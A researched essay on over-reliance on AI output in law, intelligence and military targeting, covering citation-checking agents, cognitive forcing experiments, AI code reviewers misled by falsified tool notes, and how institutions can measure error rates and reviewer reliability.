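The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not match. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, the GPT-5 agent 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents looked for other evidence, such as a later decision that cited the same case. The test had no planted errors in citations of this kind, so it doesn't show how often an agent would catch an invented case with a Westlaw number.

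Searching for other mentions of a case can also mislead, because judges often name the fake cases when they sanction someone. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both briefly included the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion after Judge Castel attached it to his ruling. Both services now put warnings on such rulings. An agent that finds a case name in a court document still has to check whether the judge was relying on the case or identifying it as fake.

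Free copies of American law reports may also lack page numbers, which often come from commercial publishers. Of the decisions the agents retrieved, 20% had no usable text or no page numbers. Even a more capable model cannot confirm which page a quotation is on if its copy has no page numbers.

A large law firm can avoid most of these limits by paying for a commercial database. Someone without a lawyer usually can't, yet Florida's rule requires the same promise from both. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there has noted that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search", but CanLII does not allow automated agents to search it. A court that makes people vouch for their citations should give them a free way to look up cases, and should let their software use it too.

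## Ways of organising work to reduce over-reliance

Automatic citation checkers work on a finished draft, after someone has read it and perhaps already believes it. An institution can also have people form their own view before they see the AI's answer, or show them the answer in a form that is easier to check. Researchers have tested several such protocols, but mostly on members of the public doing small tasks. The older experiments used systems that recommended one option from a list, while some newer ones used prose or computer code.

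### Deciding first, waiting or asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes someone think about the case. Doctors used such steps before they had AI, for example by pausing before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on people receiving AI advice. One group gave their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. A second had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button.

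The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI. These were the results for the first step, picking the ingredient to remove:

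| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but on the meals that the AI got wrong, people subjected to forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. When the measure also included the replacement ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

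Forcing also had a cost. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, but by only one point overall, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen, from about 72% to 67%. At those rates, forcing produces more right answers only if the AI is wrong more than about

5 ÷ (5 + 19) = 21%

of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, people would lose 4.75 points on its right answers and gain 0.95 on its wrong ones. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easily true of an invented case in a brief, but not of most office work.

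Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, though, they disliked forcing only mildly. On a five-point scale, they rated their willingness to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, forcing cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%. In the other half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, both halves picked the right ingredient more often with forcing, by 21 and 17 points, so the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak.

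The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The simplest, a button to click, may work as well as the others, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not guarantee that people will avoid over-relying on it. Holbrook's participants in the simulated drone missions also chose an answer before the robot gave its own, and they still reversed most of their answers when the robot's differed.

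### Later tests, including failures

The meal experiment is early work that used a simulated AI and gave participants no long text to read. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing with a language model that produced a plan for a writing task and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, some had to do both, and the rest did neither.

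The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two questions may have been no better, or even worse. But participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an institution that chose a protocol by surveying its staff could pick the weaker one. An analyst who had to list the assumptions behind the missile-brigade summary might well have written "these reports come from different people", and then checked.

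Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. It also mentions that doctors start to ignore warnings when they see too many, which is known as alert fatigue. Results in medicine were mixed even without AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in one study, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in another.

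One possible reason for the mixed results is that thinking harder helps only people who already have relevant knowledge. Most adults know that rice is starchy, so a moment's thought may be enough to reject bad advice about a meal. Few people can predict violence well, and pausing to think does not give them the knowledge they lack.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Forcing makes people spend more effort. Another approach is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of doing the task themselves or checking the AI against the benefit of getting it right, and often decide to accept the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than doing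 the task.

Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea on mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation was a route to its suggested exit, drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The drawn route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, where tracing a route is much easier than finding one, but not clearly in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation, because following them took so much work. When the route was coloured blue after it crossed a wall, no participants followed the AI's mistakes, but only 15 people saw that version. Raising the payment for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

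The same reasoning applies to misdescribed cases. In the earlier example where 2% of descriptions are wrong and a missed error costs the lawyer $3,000, reading a case costs her more than it saves. Suppose the tool now displays the relevant passage beside each claim, and comparing the two takes two minutes, or $10. Even if this catches only half of the errors, it saves

0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $30,

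and she has a reason to do it. A paragraph arguing that the case supports her would not have the same effect, because she would still have to read the case to find out whether the argument was right.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test because anyone can see a wall and the explanation always exposed the mistake. A language model may show a passage that seems to support a claim but leave out the sentence that limits it.

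### Showing a judge more than one answer

Chat programs usually display one answer at a time, which hides how much the answer might have varied. Readers respond to hedged wording whether or not the hedging is warranted, but a disagreement between answers is harder to overlook. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, demonstrates this with a 2024 insurance dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT's answer favoured "yes", and Bard's was more equivocal. Newsom described the results in a separate opinion, but they did not decide the case.

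Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini when the court published its decision. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues put the question ten times each to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, using ChainForge, a free program that sends one prompt to several models and saves every reply:

| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Leaning yes | 2 | 0 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 10 |

A judge who asked only GPT-4 would have received the same message ten times and might have considered the matter settled, but asking a second model exposed the doubt.

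In a later case, Newsom compared 30 answers about the meaning of "physically restrained", ten from each of three models. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the exercise and displayed the answers side by side, with matching colours for sentences that had similar wording and positions. Another view faded the repeated text so that the differences stood out. The 30 answers ran to more than 1,800 words, so these displays could save a judge much of the reading.

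Nielsen and colleagues warn that consistent answers are not necessarily correct, and cite an experiment in which consistent but wrong answers led people to doubt their own correct beliefs. In the question-answering game described earlier, over-reliance also rose when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Showing several answers is therefore useful mainly when they differ, and institutions should tell staff not to take agreement as confirmation.

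They also describe a display that keeps a document's full text but makes its less essential words fainter. In tests outside law, it helped people answer questions about a text faster and more accurately. It might suit intelligence reports, because it would keep the caveats that a summary leaves out.

Another proposal is evaluative AI, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as giving evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the missile brigade, such a system should list the annual exercise as a reason to discount the new fuel tanks. But a language model can write a persuasive case for either side, so the analyst would still have to check the evidence. Nielsen and colleagues demonstrate their displays but do not test them with judges, so nobody yet knows whether the displays would improve rulings.

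### When people and AI do better together

All of these protocols assume that a person should make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

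| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The clearest gains came on tasks that people already did better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and others that used the same display for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably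 because people who know birds can tell when to overrule the AI, while people who can barely spot a fake review can't.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. AI has improved greatly since then, so it will now outperform people on many more tasks, and on those tasks a person's changes may make the result worse. That doesn't justify filing AI output unread, because a lawyer who looks up a case adds evidence that she wouldn't get by comparing the AI's answer with her own impression. Courts also hold whoever signs a brief responsible for it, so in practice the lawyer must choose between working with AI and working without it. In the experiments, people working with AI did well compared with people working alone.

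In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to the person in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

Training may matter more than the original analysis suggested. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Where people received AI explanations without this feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, though its margin of error included zero. No study varied the feedback, so something else about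 those studies may explain the difference. A law firm could provide such feedback within days by telling lawyers which citations failed a check, but an intelligence agency may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right.

### A second AI as reviewer

If people lack the time to review AI output, another AI could do it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how well language models review computer code for security flaws when they also receive notes from an automatic code-analysis tool. The study used pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed. Some notes were true, and the researchers falsified others to give either a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

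The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. The largest fall among seven models tested later was 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the model checked the claims. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao told it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. Unlike an alarm, which gives a reviewer something to look for, an assurance suggests that someone has already checked. The lawyers in *Lacey* made the same mistake when they assumed a colleague had checked the citations.

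Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first sample, but by only about eight in a new one, and the smaller gain could be chance. Adding a separate checking step worked better. In one request, the model checked each claim against the code, and in the next, the reviewer received the results, including the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. The extra step doubles the number of requests to the model.

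The separate check also wrongly rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings. An institution could reasonably use such a check to challenge the tool's assurances, but should not use it to dismiss warnings.

In the code review, the function contained all the evidence, unlike a brief or a target entry. An AI reviewer that sees only a brief marked "citations verified", or a database entry marked "revalidated", cannot check that assurance. It also needs the cited decisions or recent images of the site.

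### What fits a deadline

| Protocol | Extra time | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | As long as an unaided judgement takes | Adopting a wrong answer | Reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but drone participants still gave way |
| Wait for the answer | 30 seconds per item | Adopting a wrong answer | The meal experiment |
| Ask for the answer | Seconds | Adopting a wrong answer | The meal experiment |
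| Question the plan's assumptions | One short exercise per draft | Accepting a draft built on a false premise | One experiment with 214 people |
| Show evidence that is quick to check | Less than a full check | Skipping a check because it takes too long | Maze experiments |
| Compare several models' answers | Minutes per question | Treating one answer as settled | Demonstrations only |
| Have an AI check each assurance separately | Twice as many model requests | Believing a false assurance | Clear gain for one of two models, on code |

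None of these results comes from lawyers, intelligence analysts or targeting staff at work.

A lawyer with 30 citations to check an hour before a filing deadline should look them all up, which would take about half an hour and catch nearly every invented case. Pausing for 30 seconds over each one would use up 15 minutes that she could spend on looking them up. Displaying source passages beside the claims would also help because it saves time, and an AI check would take little of her time. Deciding first is practical only if she writes down her view of the main legal point early, before she opens the tool.

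On a day with 1,000 targets, a 30-second wait for each would add a little over eight hours of work, or ten minutes for each of 50 analysts. That is manageable, but the wait would achieve very little if they had only a label and a map point to think about. It would be more useful for an analyst to look at a recent image of the site and write down what the building appears to be before seeing the database label. At five minutes per target, this would take 83 hours, or 100 minutes per analyst. Nobody has published a test of this method, but it is meant to prevent the kind of error made at Minab, where reviewers started from a false label.

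Commanders could skip such a step, as they can skip target vetting. If they allowed time to review only a tenth of the targets, staff should choose at least some of them at random. A random tenth would have had a one-in-ten chance of including the school, which a review of only the sites that the database listed as civilian or doubtful would have missed.

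## What would justify an institution's trust

Before deciding how staff should check a system's output, an institution has to decide whether the system is good enough to use, and for which tasks. That requires knowing what it would trust the system to do and what evidence could justify that trust.

### Trust that a system will meet a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to meet a contract, which is a stated or unstated expectation about what it will do in a given context. A lawyer might trust a research tool to cite only real cases without trusting it to describe them accurately. Trust also requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a system on a trivial task, where they lose nothing if it is wrong, reveals very little.

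On this account, a system is trustworthy for a contract if it can fulfill that contract, and trust is warranted only if that ability causes the trust. Suppose a well-funded company builds an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface will usually get good answers, but the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Trust that comes from fluent prose is unwarranted for the same reason.

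This definition suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, changing the system's real ability and measuring their trust again. A law firm could give some lawyers a weakened version of a research tool on practice files. Suppose the normal version is right 95% of the time and lawyers accept 90% of its answers, while the weakened version is right 70% of the time and they accept 88%. The tool's accuracy then barely affects their reliance. Jacovi and Miller note that methods for testing whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

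People may trust a system because of how it reasons or because of its record, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies or one with a long history of correct diagnoses. A language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, so an institution should depend mainly on the record. For the test behind that record to justify trust, its cases must resemble future ones, its answer key must be right, and its score must measure what the contract promises. The reported check of Lavender's accuracy would not meet the first condition if officers later lowered the threshold.

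*Trust in AI* (2022) expresses the idea as the estimated probability that a model will meet a contract, given the evidence of its behaviour. The institution weighs this probability against the possible consequences to decide how closely people should be involved. The probability has the same role as p, the chance that an output is right, in the rule for when a check is worth doing.

### Well-placed trust

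In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that we should aim to trust people who are competent, honest and reliable in the relevant respect, and refuse trust to those who are not. She said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." By that standard, a campaign to make staff more confident in AI succeeds only if it raises their confidence in the tools that deserve it.

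A tool's popularity is poor evidence that it deserves trust. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill rejects the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. Similarly, Maven's 100,000 users show that the military has adopted it, but they are poor evidence that its target data are sound.

O'Neill also argues that an audit should give people a reason to perform well and outsiders evidence they can use. Exam targets can distort the teaching they are meant to measure, and a patient may sign a consent form without understanding it. AI policies can fail in similar ways. A headquarters that counts how many reviews each officer completes will encourage quick reviews. A vendor's long technical report is little use to a judge who can't tell from it how often the tool misquotes cases.

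Some philosophers object that nobody can trust software at all. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that trust involves more than expecting good performance. Someone we trust can betray us, and we expect them to act out of goodwill or commitment. AI has no such motives, so people can only rely on it. Ryan adds that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

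The objection may be right about the meaning of "trust", but an institution needs the same evidence that a system can do the task whether it trusts the system or only relies on it. The point about responsibility matters more in practice. A firm that relies on a research tool also trusts the company behind it to disclose faults and changes honestly. *Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) therefore assesses the technology together with its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding laws and institutions. It sets a minimum standard for each instead of adding up their scores, so accurate software can't compensate for a company that hides faults, or for confusion over who checks the underlying records, as reported with Maven.

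### What an institution should require

An institution should first state the task specifically enough to test, such as "identifies every nonexistent case cited in a brief" rather than "helps with legal research." It then needs a measured error rate on that task, with a separate figure for hard inputs, because a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the system usually fails.

The institution also needs signals of doubt that track error. Jacovi and Miller compare two models that are each right half the time on yes-or-no questions. One errs at random and is useless, while the other is more likely to be right on certain kinds of case, so people who know the pattern can use it for those. A low confidence score or a hedge is useful in the same way only if errors are more common among the outputs that carry it. The institution can test this by comparing error rates for outputs with and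 without the signal.

Reviewers must be able to open the sources behind an output, and at least one check must be able to catch errors the system makes. The institution should also record what the system produced, what staff did with it and what turned out to be true. Without those records, nobody will notice when the original error rate no longer applies.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a firm tests a tool on n cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

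(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of 300 trials without an error therefore supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and a run of 3,000 supports a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the firm would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further errors, to support the 1% claim. The firm should fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until the result looks good makes the bound too low.

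Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the task. On a list of 1,000 targets, it would allow ten wrong ones. Testing for a lower rate can take a long time. Checking that 3,000 cases exist takes 50 hours at a minute each, but reading them to check how a tool described them takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases tested. If just 15 of the 300 were hard cases, the bound for hard cases is 18%, so a firm that worries about them should test many more of them. The trials may not be independent either. If the 300 citations came from ten briefs, and the tool tends to get a whole brief right or wrong, the firm has closer to ten trials and a bound of 26%. Graders also miss errors, and if they catch only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%.

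### Reviewers who miss the same errors

The chance that two reviewers both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses it given that the first did. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. If the second sees only what the first saw and reasons in the same way, the figure approaches 0.2 × 1 = 20%.

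Suppose that 15 of every 100 errors can't be detected from the file because the file itself is wrong. Two reviewers each miss those 15, along with a random five of the other 85. Together they miss about 15% of all errors, and adding more readers of the same file can't bring the rate below 15%. But a third person who checks a recent satellite image, and misses 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 3%. The repeated reviews of the Minab school needed that kind of check.

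An institution can test whether two reviewers share blind spots by giving both the same material containing 100 known errors. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about four missed errors in common. If they have 15 in common, the second reviewer adds little, catching only five of the 20 errors the first missed.

A person who begins with the AI's output is also not an independent reviewer. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) applies this to engineers looking for safety hazards. Those who start with an AI's list may spend most of their time checking its entries, and may doubt a hazard they found themselves because the AI did not list it. Siddique recommends that the people and the AI work separately before a lead analyst combines the results. The paper's argument is mathematical and relies on estimated effects rather than an experiment. It implies that an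 institution should test the whole workflow, because the same tool can improve or worsen an analysis depending on when people see its output.

### Measuring how people rely on a system

A system's error rate doesn't show whether staff rely on it well, and asking them is weaker evidence than watching what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's self-reported reliance on an AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

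Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios. People first answer alone, then see the advice and answer again:

right switches = changes to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

right refusals = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it:

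| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Right switches | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Right refusals | 71.9% | 69.5% |

People who saw only the AI's verdict could barely tell right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in about 30% of cases where it was right and 28% where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% of wrong advice that people rejected as evidence that they could recognise it fairly well, but someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would have rejected 70%. With highlighting, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about eight points, although the rise in switches to right advice was only borderline significant.

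*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the ratios by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A result of 1 means people cannot tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer's figures give about 1.05 without highlighting and 1.27 with it. An institution should look for a higher combined result, because it can easily raise either ratio alone by making staff more or less willing to switch.

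The AI was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers chose a sample on which it was right only half the time. Suppose people who saw only the verdict kept the same ratios on ordinary reviews, and their errors were independent of the AI's. They would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 86% if they always followed the AI, so their caution would mostly be under-reliance.

The ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because those cases can't show whether the person relied on the AI. An institution should count them separately, since nobody has a reason to check again. The ratios also count every mistake equally. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead measures reliance by its payoff, which would give an invented court case in a brief more weight than a needless search.

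Professionals have little published data to compare themselves with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices. Passi and colleagues add that most research assumes an output is either fully right or fully wrong. A legal memo is usually partly right and partly wrong, so a firm would have to score it claim by claim.

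### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Wrong advice may be too rare in ordinary work to measure accurately how often staff rightly refuse it. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, staff should switch to the system's answer in about 190, but should refuse wrong advice and keep their own correct answer in only about 40. A refusal rate of 70% based on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points.

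An institution can get more cases by planting errors. In a law firm, someone outside the team could add invented cases, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings to copies of AI drafts. They could also add false notes saying that a colleague has already checked the citations. Staff should know that the firm runs audits, but not which drafts contain planted errors. The firm should report results separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer who catches every invented case may miss most misdescribed rulings. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors like those is probably between 71% and 87%.

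The audit should also include correct items that look suspicious, or staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The firm must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss. A missed error in targeting material could kill someone, so auditors should plant errors only in copies that nobody can send to a strike force.

### Rare errors and new versions

Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that a more accurate system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone who checks ten outputs a day will encounter an error about once every 20 working days.

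Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 60%. The model makes a tenth as many errors, but uncaught errors fall by only 70%, from 1% of outputs to 0.3%. The institution is better off, but if it assumed that reviewers still missed only 20% of errors, it would expect uncaught errors in just 0.1% of outputs.

This also affects planted-error audits. If auditors plant errors in a fifth of the drafts for one week, reviewers will probably be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting a few errors throughout the year would give a more realistic rate and might keep reviewers alert. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

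A new version of a model can also make evidence about the old one unreliable. Jacovi and Miller quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who becomes "tentative and skeptical" about many functions of his word processor after each upgrade. A newer model can be worse at a particular task. In the Princeton researchers' test, a default ChatGPT model from late 2025 produced false citations more often than one from 2024.

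If a firm needed 300 clean trials to approve the old version, it can't simply count them towards the new one. It can reduce the work of retesting by keeping a private set of cases with known answers. If the two versions' verdicts match on 270 of 300 cases, graders need to examine only the other 30. This works less well for prose, because two versions may word every answer differently. The firm should also add new cases regularly, since old ones may stop resembling its current work. Its contract with the vendor should require notice of changes and, if possible, let the firm keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

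### Citations, forecasts and targets

| Requirement | Citations | Forecasts | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Easy | Possible if the event and deadline are precise | Easier for a building's use than for a person's role |
| Measured error rate, including hard cases | Feasible now | Feasible for routine events, but not for rare crises | Feasible for buildings whose use is known, but rarely for people |
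| Signals of doubt that track error | Testable | Testable with many similar forecasts | Testable only where the truth is known |
| Sources open to inspection | Mostly, apart from paywalls | Yes, for analysts with access | Yes, if officers have access and time |
| Check that fails independently | A legal database and the decision itself | Separate sources for the underlying facts | Recent images, public maps or separate intelligence |
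| Recorded outcomes | Yes | Yes, though sometimes years later | Often incomplete or disputed |

A law firm can meet all six requirements for judging whether a case exists. It can meet most of them for judging whether a case supports a claim, although lawyers will sometimes disagree about whether it does. An intelligence agency can meet the requirements for routine forecasts. For a rare crisis, it can test how well a system finds and reports the evidence, but it will never have 300 comparable crises on which to test the forecast.

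Target identifications are harder to check because a strike may destroy the evidence of who was there. The force that fired may also be the only one able to investigate, and it may record a dead man as a militant because the system had identified him as one. If so, the system's output is being checked against itself, and its measured accuracy will be high however many people it misidentifies.

A lack of confirmed errors is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a force carries out 300 strikes and confirms no mistakes, but investigators established the truth in only 20 cases. Only those 20 count as error-free trials, so the upper bound on the error rate is 14%, rather than the 1% that 300 would give. Even the 14% figure assumes the 20 cases are typical, and the truth may be easier to establish in some kinds of strike than in others.

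Armed forces could still test one part of the task, detecting outdated records. They could take buildings whose current use is known, such as schools and barracks in their own country, give a system outdated records for some of them and measure how often it flags those records. This would produce an actual error rate, though the rate might be higher in a country where public information is scarce.

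An army can run a similar test of a system's judgement that a man is a militant only if someone can assemble a large, representative group of people whose status is known from independent evidence. Without such a group, the army could be justified in trusting the system to find every report that mentions a phone number, but not in trusting its judgement that the person carrying the phone is a lawful target.
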